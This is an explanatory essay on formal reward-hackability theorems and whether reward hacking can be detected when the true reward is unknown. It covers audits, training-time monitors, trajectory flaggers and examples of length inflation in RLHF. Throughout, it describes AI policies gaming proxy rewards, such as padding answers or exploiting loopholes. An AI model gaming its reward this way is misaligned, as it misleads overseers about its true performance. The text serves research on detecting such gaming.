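# What formal results on reward hackability imply for detecting gaming with reward models

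## What are proxy rewards, gaming and detection?

Reinforcement learning improves a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on robots, game-playing programs and, on a very large scale, language models, where the score is supposed to track how good an answer is. Nobody has a formula for answer quality, so developers optimize a substitute, called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that would express what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats the true reward as unobserved by definition.

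Optimizing the proxy sometimes produces behaviour that is worse by the true reward. This is usually called reward hacking or *gaming*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account of when two reward functions allow it, and further theorems have followed. People who want to detect gaming often cite these theorems, although proving that gaming can happen is different from detecting it when it does.

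### Policies, returns and visit counts

The theorems model the world as a set of states and a set of actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and each step earns a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The *return* of a policy is its average total reward, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

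There is a second way to compute the same total. Instead of going through the sequence step by step, collect all the occasions on which the policy takes action a in state s. Every one of them earns the same R(s, a). Their joint contribution is therefore R(s, a) times the number of occasions, provided that an occasion at step t counts as γᵗ rather than as 1. This discounted number is the *visit count* F(s, a). Summing over all pairs of state and action gives the return J:

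J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) scales the visit counts to add up to 1, which makes them a probability distribution called the occupancy measure. The return is then the average reward of a state and action drawn from this distribution.

In this formula the rewards are fixed weights, so return is linear in the visit counts. If one policy's visit counts lie halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between their returns, and this holds for every reward function at once, the proxy and the true reward alike. (Averaging the action probabilities of two policies is not the same as averaging their visit counts. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway: someone who picks a direction at random and sticks to it behaves quite differently from someone who picks afresh at every step.)

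*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the relationship between proxy and true rewards geometrically. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a convex body with flat sides, and each corner belongs to a policy that never randomizes. A reward function is a direction in that space, and optimizing it means going as far in that direction as the body allows. How badly a proxy and a true reward can conflict therefore depends on the angle between their directions and the shape of the body.

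Language models allow a simpler version, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one step. The visit count is then the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). The return is the average score.

### How developers train and use a reward model

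A *reward model* is a proxy that developers learn from data, usually from human comparisons. The recipe in general use owes much to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained simulated robots and players of Atari games without giving them the score. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. A neural network then learned to give each clip a number r such that

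P(first clip preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two options get equal numbers, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human judgement was enough for most of the tasks. Gaming was already a concern in this early work on the method, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the policy was changing kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

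With language models, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers can use the resulting reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score higher, but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from, the *base policy*. The penalty is a weight β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that does best under this arrangement has a simple form, which Lamparth and colleagues use throughout:

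new probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(r / β)

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to where it began and the less the scores influence it. The alternative, *best-of-n*, draws n responses from the unchanged language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

### Could be gamed, is being gamed, someone can tell

Answer length is the standard example of gaming a proxy reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on the WebGPT question-answering dataset. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and the reward went up. Only 2% of the gain remained when they compared answers of similar length.

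Suppose a reward model overvalues long answers. A question has three possible replies, one short, one thorough and one padded. The thorough and padded replies are equally long. The true rewards are 6, 10 and 4, respectively, but the reward model gives 5, 8 and 9. Two language models, A and B, train against it with β = 1. The scores and starting probabilities are invented, and the other numbers follow from the formula above.

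| Policy | Short | Thorough | Padded | Return under the reward model | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before training | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| A after training | 15.5% | 73.9% | 10.6% | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| B before training | 80.0% | 1.0% | 19.0% | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| B after training | 7.0% | 1.8% | 91.2% | 8.7 | 4.2 |

The reward model *could be gamed* because it ranks padded answers above thorough ones, while the true reward ranks them below. The two reward functions therefore rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and such a pair of functions is called *hackable*. Hackability is a property of the two functions and doesn't depend on a language model or training run, so it is equally true for A and for B.

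Whether the reward model *is being gamed* depends on the training run and has to be judged against a baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the base policy as that baseline, so gaming has occurred if the true return is lower after optimization than before. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps that definition. By this standard, B's run counts as gaming and A's does not, even though both use the same reward model and penalty. The runs differ in how often the base policy padded its answers before training.

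Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Karwowski and colleagues measured something close to hacking in simulation. They generated small artificial environments with random reward functions, optimized proxies at increasing strength, and saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their experiments. This is a weaker condition than the one Laidlaw and colleagues use, because the true reward can fall from its peak without ending below its starting point. Even so, about four in five experiments did not meet it, although almost any two random reward functions rank some pair of policies differently.

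Whether *someone can tell* depends on what they can see. An observer might see only answer lengths and the reward model's scores. In both runs, the share of long answers rises from 20% to above 80% and the score improves, though B's improves more. The observer couldn't tell from these figures that B's run is the bad one. Someone who could read the answers and distinguish thoroughness from padding would know at once.

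Real runs can look much like this. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, against the same reward model, and the answers of both at least doubled in length. They tested both models on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses another language model to judge answers, without correcting for length. The 4B model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 and the 8B model's from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, where they reported a win rate that corrects for length, the 8B model rose from 50.2 to 53.5, but the 4B model fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

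If we treat the length-corrected win rate as the true reward, the smaller model gamed the reward model and the larger one did not. An observer who had only the uncorrected win rate would have judged both runs successful. But the corrected win rate is also a proxy. Someone who thinks the correction is too strong could dispute that the smaller model gamed the reward model, and we don't have the true reward to check who is right.

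### Auditing, monitoring and flagging

"Detecting reward hacking" can mean several jobs, which differ in what the verdict is about.

An audit examines the reward model before anyone optimizes against it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models for length bias with school arithmetic problems. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer stretched to nearly three times as many words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. None of the five did. The oldest favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones scored verbose correct answers lower than concise ones, sometimes below wrong answers. An audit can also be adversarial. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active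 Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one policy searches for exploits in a frozen reward model while a second network learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations.

An audit of the invented reward model above would give the same result whether the developers went on to train A or B, so it can't be used to predict which run will go wrong. Lamparth and colleagues prove a strong version of this for corrections that remove one bias, such as length, from a reward model. They construct four cases that agree on everything an auditor could compute from a fixed set of audit data, even an auditor who knows the true reward of every item in it. The cases differ only in the base policy. After optimization, the correction works in one case, works with a side effect in another, and fails in the other two. The real examples are consistent with this. Li and colleagues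 trained against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues audited, and chat answers doubled in length. An auditor who had concluded from arithmetic problems that newer reward models favor shorter answers would have had no warning of this.

Monitoring means checking during a training run whether the policy is getting worse by the true reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two kinds of monitor that have no access to the right answer. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other is a language model judge, which is given a description of the task that does not mention its loophole. The experimenters can grade both monitors because they know the loophole and therefore have ground-truth labels, which are not available in an ordinary training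 run.

Detection also depends on which quantity the monitor tracks. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against the same Skywork reward model with a length penalty. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. A monitor that tracked only length would have shown steady progress while accuracy fell.

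Flagging concerns a single output or a single *trajectory*, the full record of what an agent did on one task. *hacktrace* (2026) trains a detector to flag the trajectories of coding agents. It labels each trajectory by what happened in it, whereas some earlier work labelled it by whether the model that produced it was a hacking variant or a control. Labelling what happened makes it possible to separate shortcuts that an agent attempted from exploits that succeeded. Verdicts on individual outputs do not add up in any simple way to a verdict on the training run. For example, Model A pads ten times as often after training as before, so a perfect flagger would raise ten times as many alarms, even though the model's true return has risen by two points.

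Wang and colleagues instead sort detectors by whether they work during training, during use or afterwards on a frozen model, because a detector whose output feeds back into training becomes another thing the policy can exploit. That is a good reason, but a detector that works during training may assess the reward model, the training run or a single response, and evidence that it does one of these well is weak evidence that it does the others well.

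Skalse and colleagues take the true and proxy reward functions as given and ask whether the two functions rank any two policies in opposite order. They assume nothing about the path optimization takes. Other results add assumptions about the optimizer, the size of the proxy's error, or the data behind the proxy. Interpreting each result requires knowing whether it supports the claim that a proxy could be gamed, that it is being gamed, or that someone who cannot observe the true reward can detect the gaming.

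## What do the hackability theorems prove?

With few exceptions, any two reward functions are hackable, as Skalse and colleagues prove, and the exceptions depend mostly on which policies one allows. (NeurIPS, the conference that published their paper, lists it under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

### The definition

Take an environment, a set of policies Π, and two reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* relative to Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

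J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two policies that meet this condition are called a *witness*, and a pair of reward functions with no witness is *unhackable*. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either function doesn't count. An unhackable proxy can therefore give equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it can't reverse their order.

Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, which leaves no preference to reverse. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, so a trivial proxy can't mislead an optimizer, but it can't guide one either. The interesting question is whether a proxy can leave out part of the true reward, still distinguish between some policies, and never rank a worse policy above a better one.

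Skalse and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. They assume nothing else about how actions lead from one state to another.

### A robot with three rooms

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function gives each room a value, and the robot's reward is the total for the rooms it cleans. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. One proxy, [1, 1, 0], gives the kitchen no value, and another, [1, 0, 0], gives no value to the bedroom or the kitchen. A robot that never randomizes has eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean.

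| Rooms cleaned | True return | Return under [1, 1, 0] | Return under [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic earns more under it (1) than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0), while the true returns are 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms.

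The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable on these eight policies. If one policy scores higher than another under this proxy, it cleans at least one more of the two rooms the proxy counts. The other policy can make up for that only by cleaning the kitchen, which is worth one room, so at best it ties in true return. Such a proxy is desirable because it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, even though it omits a third of what the owner wants.

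It only just works, though. If the kitchen were worth 1.1 to the owner, cleaning it alone would be truly better than cleaning the attic alone, but the proxy would rank the attic higher. Treating different values as equal can cause the same problem as omitting them. Skalse and colleagues consider an owner with true values [1, 1.5, 2] and a proxy that counts rooms, which is an unhackable pair. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the kitchen alone becomes worth more than the attic and bedroom together, and the room count becomes hackable. They found no simpler rule for what a proxy can safely leave out than checking that no two sets of rooms form a witness.

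### What happens when the robot can randomize

The proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. One policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns 1 under the proxy and has a true return of 2. Another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time, which on average earns 1.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. The second policy scores higher under the proxy even though its true return is lower. This happens because randomizing adds policies that lie between the eight in the table, and the proxy ranks some of those in the wrong order.

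There is a general recipe for finding such policies. It uses a robot that cleans everything with probability p and otherwise cleans nothing, because these are the best and worst options under both reward functions. The robot matches the attic-and-kitchen policy's proxy return of 1 when p is 1/2, and its true return of 2 when p is 2/3. Any p between these values gives a witness. At p = 7/12, the robot's proxy return is about 1.17, which is higher than the attic-and-kitchen policy's, but its true return is 1.75, which is lower. The recipe fails only if the two matching probabilities are equal for every policy, and in that case the two reward functions are equivalent.

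In an environment with many steps, this argument needs policies with memory, because the robot has to toss its coin once at the start and then stick to the result. Most of the theory considers policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Skalse and colleagues needed a different proof for these policies, which they give for their Theorem 1.

The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an *open set*, meaning that the policy set includes a policy whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in any way without leaving the set. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on such a set, they must be equivalent. The set of all policies contains an open set, so for a non-trivial true reward, no proxy on it can be both non-trivial and unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

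The proof uses the fact that return is linear in the visit counts. It shows that if two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, any two policies with equal return under the first also have equal return under the second.

1. The two policies may lie far from the open set, so the proof replaces them with stand-ins. Start from a policy inside the open set and, in the space of visit counts, draw a straight line from it to each of the two tied policies. Go the same small fraction of the way along both lines, and the two points reached are still inside. Because return is linear, these stand-ins tie under a reward function exactly when the original policies do.
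2. The points that have the same return as one stand-in under the first function form a flat surface through it. The same is true of the second function. If these surfaces were different, they would cross, and between them would lie a wedge of points with a higher return under the first function and a lower one under the second. There is room to move in every direction, so part of the wedge consists of visit counts that some policy achieves. That policy and the stand-in would be a witness. Since the pair is unhackable, the two surfaces must be the same.
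3. The stand-ins tie under the first function, so both lie on this shared surface. They therefore tie under the second function as well, and so do the original policies.

The two reward functions thus have the same ties. If one function ranks policy A strictly above policy B, the other can neither tie them nor reverse their order, so both functions rank the policies in the same order.

One step of the proof needs a lemma that small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every feasible direction. Skalse and colleagues prove this by showing how to recover a policy from its visit counts. In any state the policy visits, the probability of an action is the count for that action in that state divided by the state's total count.

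Equivalence is a severe requirement. Since both returns are linear, identical order means that one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For a language model that answers a prompt in one step, a reward model may add a different constant for every prompt, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Apart from that it has to reproduce the true reward exactly, up to a single scale. A reward model that is slightly too generous to a single response is already hackable. (The abstract of the paper goes too far when it says that two reward functions can be unhackable on all policies only if one of them is constant. The theorem also allows equivalent ones.)

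The theorem does not determine how large the wedge is. If the proxy and the true reward point in directions 10 degrees apart in the space of visit counts, then one in 18 of the directions that raise the proxy lowers the true reward, counting all directions equally. The fraction is one in 180 at 1 degree and one in two at 90 degrees. All three pairs are hackable.

### Good policies, nearly deterministic policies and policies near the start

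One might object that no sensible training run would produce the witness policies. Training tends to produce policies that score well on the proxy, so perhaps policies that score badly shouldn't count. Or perhaps erratic policies shouldn't count, since many trained policies choose nearly the same action every time.

Corollary 2 resolves both objections. It covers the set of policies whose return is within ε of the best, for any margin ε above 0, and the set of policies that take some action with probability at least δ in each state, for any δ below 1. Theorem 1 applies to both sets because each contains an open set.

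The robot example shows how this can happen. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], the best possible return is 2, which a robot achieves by always cleaning the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. A second robot always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 19 times out of 20, for a proxy return of 1.95. Both are nearly optimal by the proxy, and neither randomizes much. But their true returns are 2 and 2.95, so the robot with the higher proxy return cleans almost one room fewer on average.

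Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* (2025), adds that the result also holds for the policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. This matters for language models trained with a KL penalty. The penalty may well limit how much true reward a run can lose, but it doesn't make the reward model unhackable. Even a tiny neighbourhood of the base policy contains pairs of policies where the one the reward model scores higher has lower true reward.

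### Finite policy sets, and a correction

Theorem 1 does not apply to the eight deterministic robots because eight separate points contain no open set. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this exception. They claimed that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is a second reward function that is non-trivial, unhackable with the first and not equivalent to it. The only requirement is that at least two of the policies have different visit counts.

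The proof constructs the second function by gradually changing the first into its negative, which reverses every strict preference. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before the preference between them can reverse. The construction stops at the first new tie. The function at that point gives equal returns to some policies that the original ranked differently, but it reverses no preferences, so the pair is unhackable but not equivalent. The new function would be trivial if all the policies tied at once, so the path from the first function to its negative has to avoid the trivial reward functions.

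*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that such a route doesn't always exist. Suppose the set contains only two policies, P and Q. A reward function that ties them is trivial, so a non-trivial one must rank P above Q or Q above P. Two non-trivial functions are equivalent if they agree on the order and hackable if they disagree, so the promised second function doesn't exist.

The original proof miscounts dimensions. A trivial reward function must give P and Q the same return, whatever that return is. This is one condition on the reward function, but the proof counts it as two. The reward functions that satisfy one linear condition form a flat surface that divides the space in half, with the original function on one side and its negative on the other, so every path between them must cross it. If there were two independent conditions, the trivial functions would form a thinner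 set, and a path could go around it, as it could go around a line in a room.

More policies don't help if their visit counts all lie on one straight line, as they do when every policy is a mixture of the same two. Return then rises steadily along the line, falls steadily, or stays constant, so the only two non-trivial orders are the reverse of each other. The corrected Theorem 2 requires visit counts that do not all lie on one line. Three policies are enough if their visit counts form a triangle. If their true returns are 3, 2 and 1, a proxy can give them 3, 2 and 2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the omission of this requirement a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions of the 2022 paper intact, and that seems right.

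Theorem 3 gives a dimension-counting test for whether a reward function on a finite policy set has a non-trivial *simplification*. A simplification is an unhackable proxy that assigns equal value to some policies that differ in true reward, while keeping all existing ties. A corollary states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and no two of them tie under the true reward. The example with P and Q is also a counterexample to this corollary, and the same extra condition fixes it.

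In a summary of the result for the finite cases, Skalse calls it "unlikely to be very helpful in practice" and explains these proxies as essentially the result of slightly perturbing the true reward. A designer would already need to have the true reward to perturb it. The robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] is more than a slight perturbation, but the designer still has to know that the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

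Small policy sets are more useful for stating what one wants from a particular training run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a set of two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired reward function, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable relative to that set. If the optimized policy scores strictly higher than the reference on the repaired reward, it therefore scores at least as high on the true reward. This guarantee is close to the base-policy standard for gaming that Laidlaw and colleagues use.

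Another natural choice is the set of policies that a training run passes through. For the two invented language models trained against a reward model that rewards padding, the reward model is hackable on the set of all policies. But as the penalty weight β falls from very large values to 1, model A's true return rises throughout, along with its score, so the pair is unhackable relative to the policies on A's path. Model B's true return falls from the start, so the pair is hackable on B's path. This version of hackability describes what we want to know about a run, but checking it requires knowing the true return of every policy along the way.

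### A more general theorem

The correction was a by-product of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which is mainly about *world models*, or learned predictions of how an environment responds to actions. An agent can plan inside such a model without acting in the real environment. The paper calls a world model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. The reward function is the same in the model and in reality, and only the consequences of actions differ.

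The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over to this case, although it resembles hackability with the roles switched. Return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, because an error about one step changes which states the agent reaches at every later step. The 2026 paper therefore works directly with the action probabilities and relies on the weaker property that return is a ratio of two polynomials in them. Such functions are smooth, and their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere.

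The argument compares gradients, the directions in which each return rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step from there can raise one return and lower the other, so the returns rank the policies before and after the step in opposite order. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the rigidity of these functions extends the agreement to all policies, and the two orders are identical. So on any policy set that contains an open set, two non-trivial returns that are not equivalent rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues is the special case in which only the rewards differ.

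The gradient argument also applies to real language models, which Theorem 1 strictly doesn't cover. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so the policies it can represent contain no open set in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite policy sets without an open set allow non-trivial unhackable reward pairs and others don't, and they leave the general case unsolved. But the gradient step works just as well with the network's parameters in place of action probabilities. Wherever the gradients of the proxy and true returns point in different directions, some small update raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A learned reward model is very unlikely to avoid this everywhere.

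Theorem 2 has no general counterpart for world models on finite policy sets. The 2026 paper gives an example with three policies whose visit counts do not lie on one line, in which every possible world model produces the same order. No world model in that example can therefore be unexploitable and also rank the policies differently.

### How much weight the definition can bear

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A single reversal, meaning two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, makes the pair of rewards hackable, however small the difference in return and however unlikely training is to find it. They suggest ignoring differences in true return below some threshold, or measuring how many pairs of policies are in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the first suggestion to world models and counts a reversal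 only if both returns differ by more than ε. It proves that no reversal of that size can occur if the model is accurate enough for the length of the planning horizon. The guarantee can be very loose. In one of the paper's examples, where returns cannot exceed 10, the largest actual reversal is 0.66, but the theorem rules out only reversals above 8.79.

The definition is also symmetric, since swapping the proxy and the true reward changes nothing. Skalse and colleagues regard this as the main problem with its strictness. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return can make the proxy hackable just as easily as a policy with the opposite profile, although an optimizer is unlikely to find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The dishwashing reward counts as hackable because such a policy exists, but this is no cause for concern.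 They do worry about *simple* policies with low proxy and high true return, because training could pass through these early on, when everything seems to be going well, and then move away from them. A better measure would weight each sequence of policies by how likely training is to produce it, but this requires assumptions about the optimizer that the theorems were designed to do without.

For the same reason, hackability doesn't guarantee gaming. Suppose the cleaning robot has time for every room, and training adjusts the probability of cleaning each one separately. The robot starts out cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy, [1, 0, 0], rewards only cleaning the attic. Gradient ascent on the proxy makes the robot more likely to clean the attic and doesn't change the other probabilities, so its true return rises from 2 to 3. Now suppose the attic takes as long as the other two rooms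 together, and the robot doesn't have time for all three. The same training leads it to clean the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, and its true return falls from 2 to 1. The proxy is hackable in both cases, but the robot games it only in the second.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that hackability doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They compare a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and call it detrimental only if it does worse than that. By this standard the robot in the second house is still useful, because the owner has a cleaner attic than with no robot. The theorems compare policies only with each other, so their results are equally compatible with a disappointing robot and a disastrous one.

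Skalse and colleagues nevertheless draw strong practical conclusions. They argue that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, because it can't rank all policies as those values do. They also say that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Theorem 1 does imply that a reward model is hackable if it has an error that affects how it ranks policies. The claim that such models can't be safely optimized goes further than the theorem, since many hackable proxies can be optimized to some extent without harm. But unless the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, the theorem rules out a guarantee, covering all policies, that every improvement in proxy return is safe.

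Skalse and colleagues need only this weaker point to support their advice, which is to train a policy with a learned reward in a safe and controlled setting and then validate the policy before deployment. Validation examines the policy that training produced, so it can succeed even though the reward model is hackable. But it needs some evidence about the true reward that doesn't come from the reward model.

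## Do the theorems say anything about detection when the true reward is unknown?

The hackability theorems hold whether or not anyone knows the true reward, because they cover every pair of reward functions, whichever function expresses what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues can therefore conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable without examining one. The theorems assume that the true reward is a fixed function that ranks some policies above others, and that the learned function ranks policies at least slightly differently.

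To show that two particular policies are a witness, someone has to find out which has the higher true return. The cleaning robot example is easy to follow because the owner's values are written down, one point per room. Detection always concerns a particular case, and usually nobody has written the values down.

### One training run, two possible true rewards

Suppose an observer watches a training run turn policy π into policy π′ while the proxy return rises. The observer knows everything except the true reward: the proxy's formula, the rules of the environment, and the exact visit counts F and F′ of the two policies. Can the observer tell whether π′ is better?

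The true reward might equal the proxy. In that case the true return rose by exactly as much as the proxy return.

But it might instead be R(s, a) = F(s, a) − F′(s, a), which rewards whatever the policy used to do more often and penalizes whatever it does more often now. Return is the sum of rewards times visit counts, so the true return changed by

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ (F − F′) · (F′ − F) = −Σ (F − F′)²

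The sum of squares is zero only if the two policies have the same visit counts. Their proxy returns differ, so their visit counts must differ too, which means the true return fell.

The observer's evidence is the same in both cases. The proxy scores depend on the proxy and the policy, and the visit counts depend on the policy and the environment. Training followed the proxy, so it would have gone the same way in either case. A detector that uses only this evidence gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Randomizing doesn't help, because a detector that flags the bad run with probability q also flags the good run with probability q.

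One example is the invented language model A, which learned to write thorough answers. It answers in a single step, so the visit counts are the probabilities of its three responses.

| | Before training | After training | Reward if the reward model is right | Reward if it is F − F′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80.0% | 15.5% | 5 | 0.645 |
| Thorough | 19.0% | 73.9% | 8 | −0.549 |
| Padded | 1.0% | 10.6% | 9 | −0.096 |
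| Return before training | | | 5.6 | 0.41 |
| Return after training | | | 7.6 | −0.32 |

Ordinary preferences can have the same effect as the contrived-looking reward in the last column. For a user who values short answers at 10 and both kinds of long answer at 4, the return falls from 8.8 to 4.9. Among the reward functions that distinguish the two policies, exactly half the directions rank π′ below π, because flipping the sign of a reward function reverses the comparison.

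Skalse and colleagues don't make this argument, but it needs only the linearity of return that their own proof uses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same difference of visit counts, but to turn any exploitable world model into an example of a hackable pair of rewards. Theorem 1 starts with two reward functions and finds two policies that they rank in opposite order, whereas the argument here starts with two policies and finds a reward function that reverses their order. This is closer to the position of an observer, who has the policies but not the reward function.

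Any detector that works therefore uses information about the true reward from outside the proxy scores and the policy's behaviour. This is easy to overlook when the information is uncontroversial. A monitor that flags a coding agent for editing its own tests relies on someone's judgement that the designers don't want edited tests. A monitor for sudden changes in behaviour detects only the changes, so someone has to add the belief that they tend to be bad. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) plots training accuracy diverging from test accuracy as models exploit loopholes, and the outside information in that case is the test set.

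Confidence in the reward model is also outside information. On its own, it implies that a run with rising scores is going well, which is what a detector is supposed to check. It is more useful when stated as an explicit bound on the proxy's error.

### Where the missing information can come from

The closest published result concerns an agent that learns from rewards it can't trust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the true reward R in each state lies between 0 and 1, and that a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. Every such world has a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption function reverses this flip, then applies the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add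 up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. It follows that, if the corruption function can be any function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

In one of the paper's examples, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Switching to baking cakes might not fix the problem, because the robot's observations are also consistent with the cake reward being corrupt and the shower reward being real.

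Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between the observed and the true reward. Their next, less obvious result is that an agent that reasons carefully about corruption can still do almost as badly as possible, even if only a few states can be corrupt and the agent can move around freely. It settles on the state that looks best given its observations, and that state may be corrupt.

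A second reading of the same reward, taken from a different state, helps identify the true reward. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one gives corrupt readings. If an agent can read a state's reward only while in that state, and it reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, it can rule out only one of the four possible reward functions. If each state also gives a reading for the other, and both give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, only one reward function remains, because any other would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward when it can read every state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the correct readings outnumber the corrupt ones.

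A second evaluator can supply the missing information only if there is a limit on how many evaluators can be wrong. If all of them may be wrong in a consistent way, the mirror world is possible again.

#### Human comparisons

Human comparisons can in principle provide all the information needed to detect gaming. In the standard model of human choice, the probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends on the difference between the two options' true rewards, so the difference can be calculated from the probability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates an earlier result that follows from this. If raters see everything that happened and choose according to the model, the choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine the return of every trajectory up to one added constant. The constant shifts the expected return of every policy equally,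 so the comparisons also determine whether π′ is better than π.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to check whether a source of data is good enough for a given purpose. The method groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. The data suffice if all the functions in each group lead to the same answer. For detection, the question is whether π′ is worse than π. Ideal comparisons pass this test. Proxy scores and behaviour fail it completely because they would be the same for any true reward, which puts all reward functions in one group, including some that make π′ worse than π and some that don't.

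They pass because raters make mistakes. A rater who always picks the better option reveals the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. Suppose raters consistently rank the thorough answer first, the short one second and the padded one third. If the true rewards are 10, 6 and 4, model A's return rises from 6.7 to 8.7 during training. If they are 10, 9.9 and 0, the order is the same, but model A's return falls from 9.8 to 8.9, because it produces many fewer short answers, which were nearly as good as thorough ones, and more padded answers, which are worth nothing. Even perfect rankings of the individual answers are therefore not enough to determine whether training helped.

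The positive result calls for caution because, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues stress, it depends heavily on the exact form of the raters' noise and on unlimited data. Real raters don't err according to a formula, and a wrong formula gives the wrong size for the gaps.

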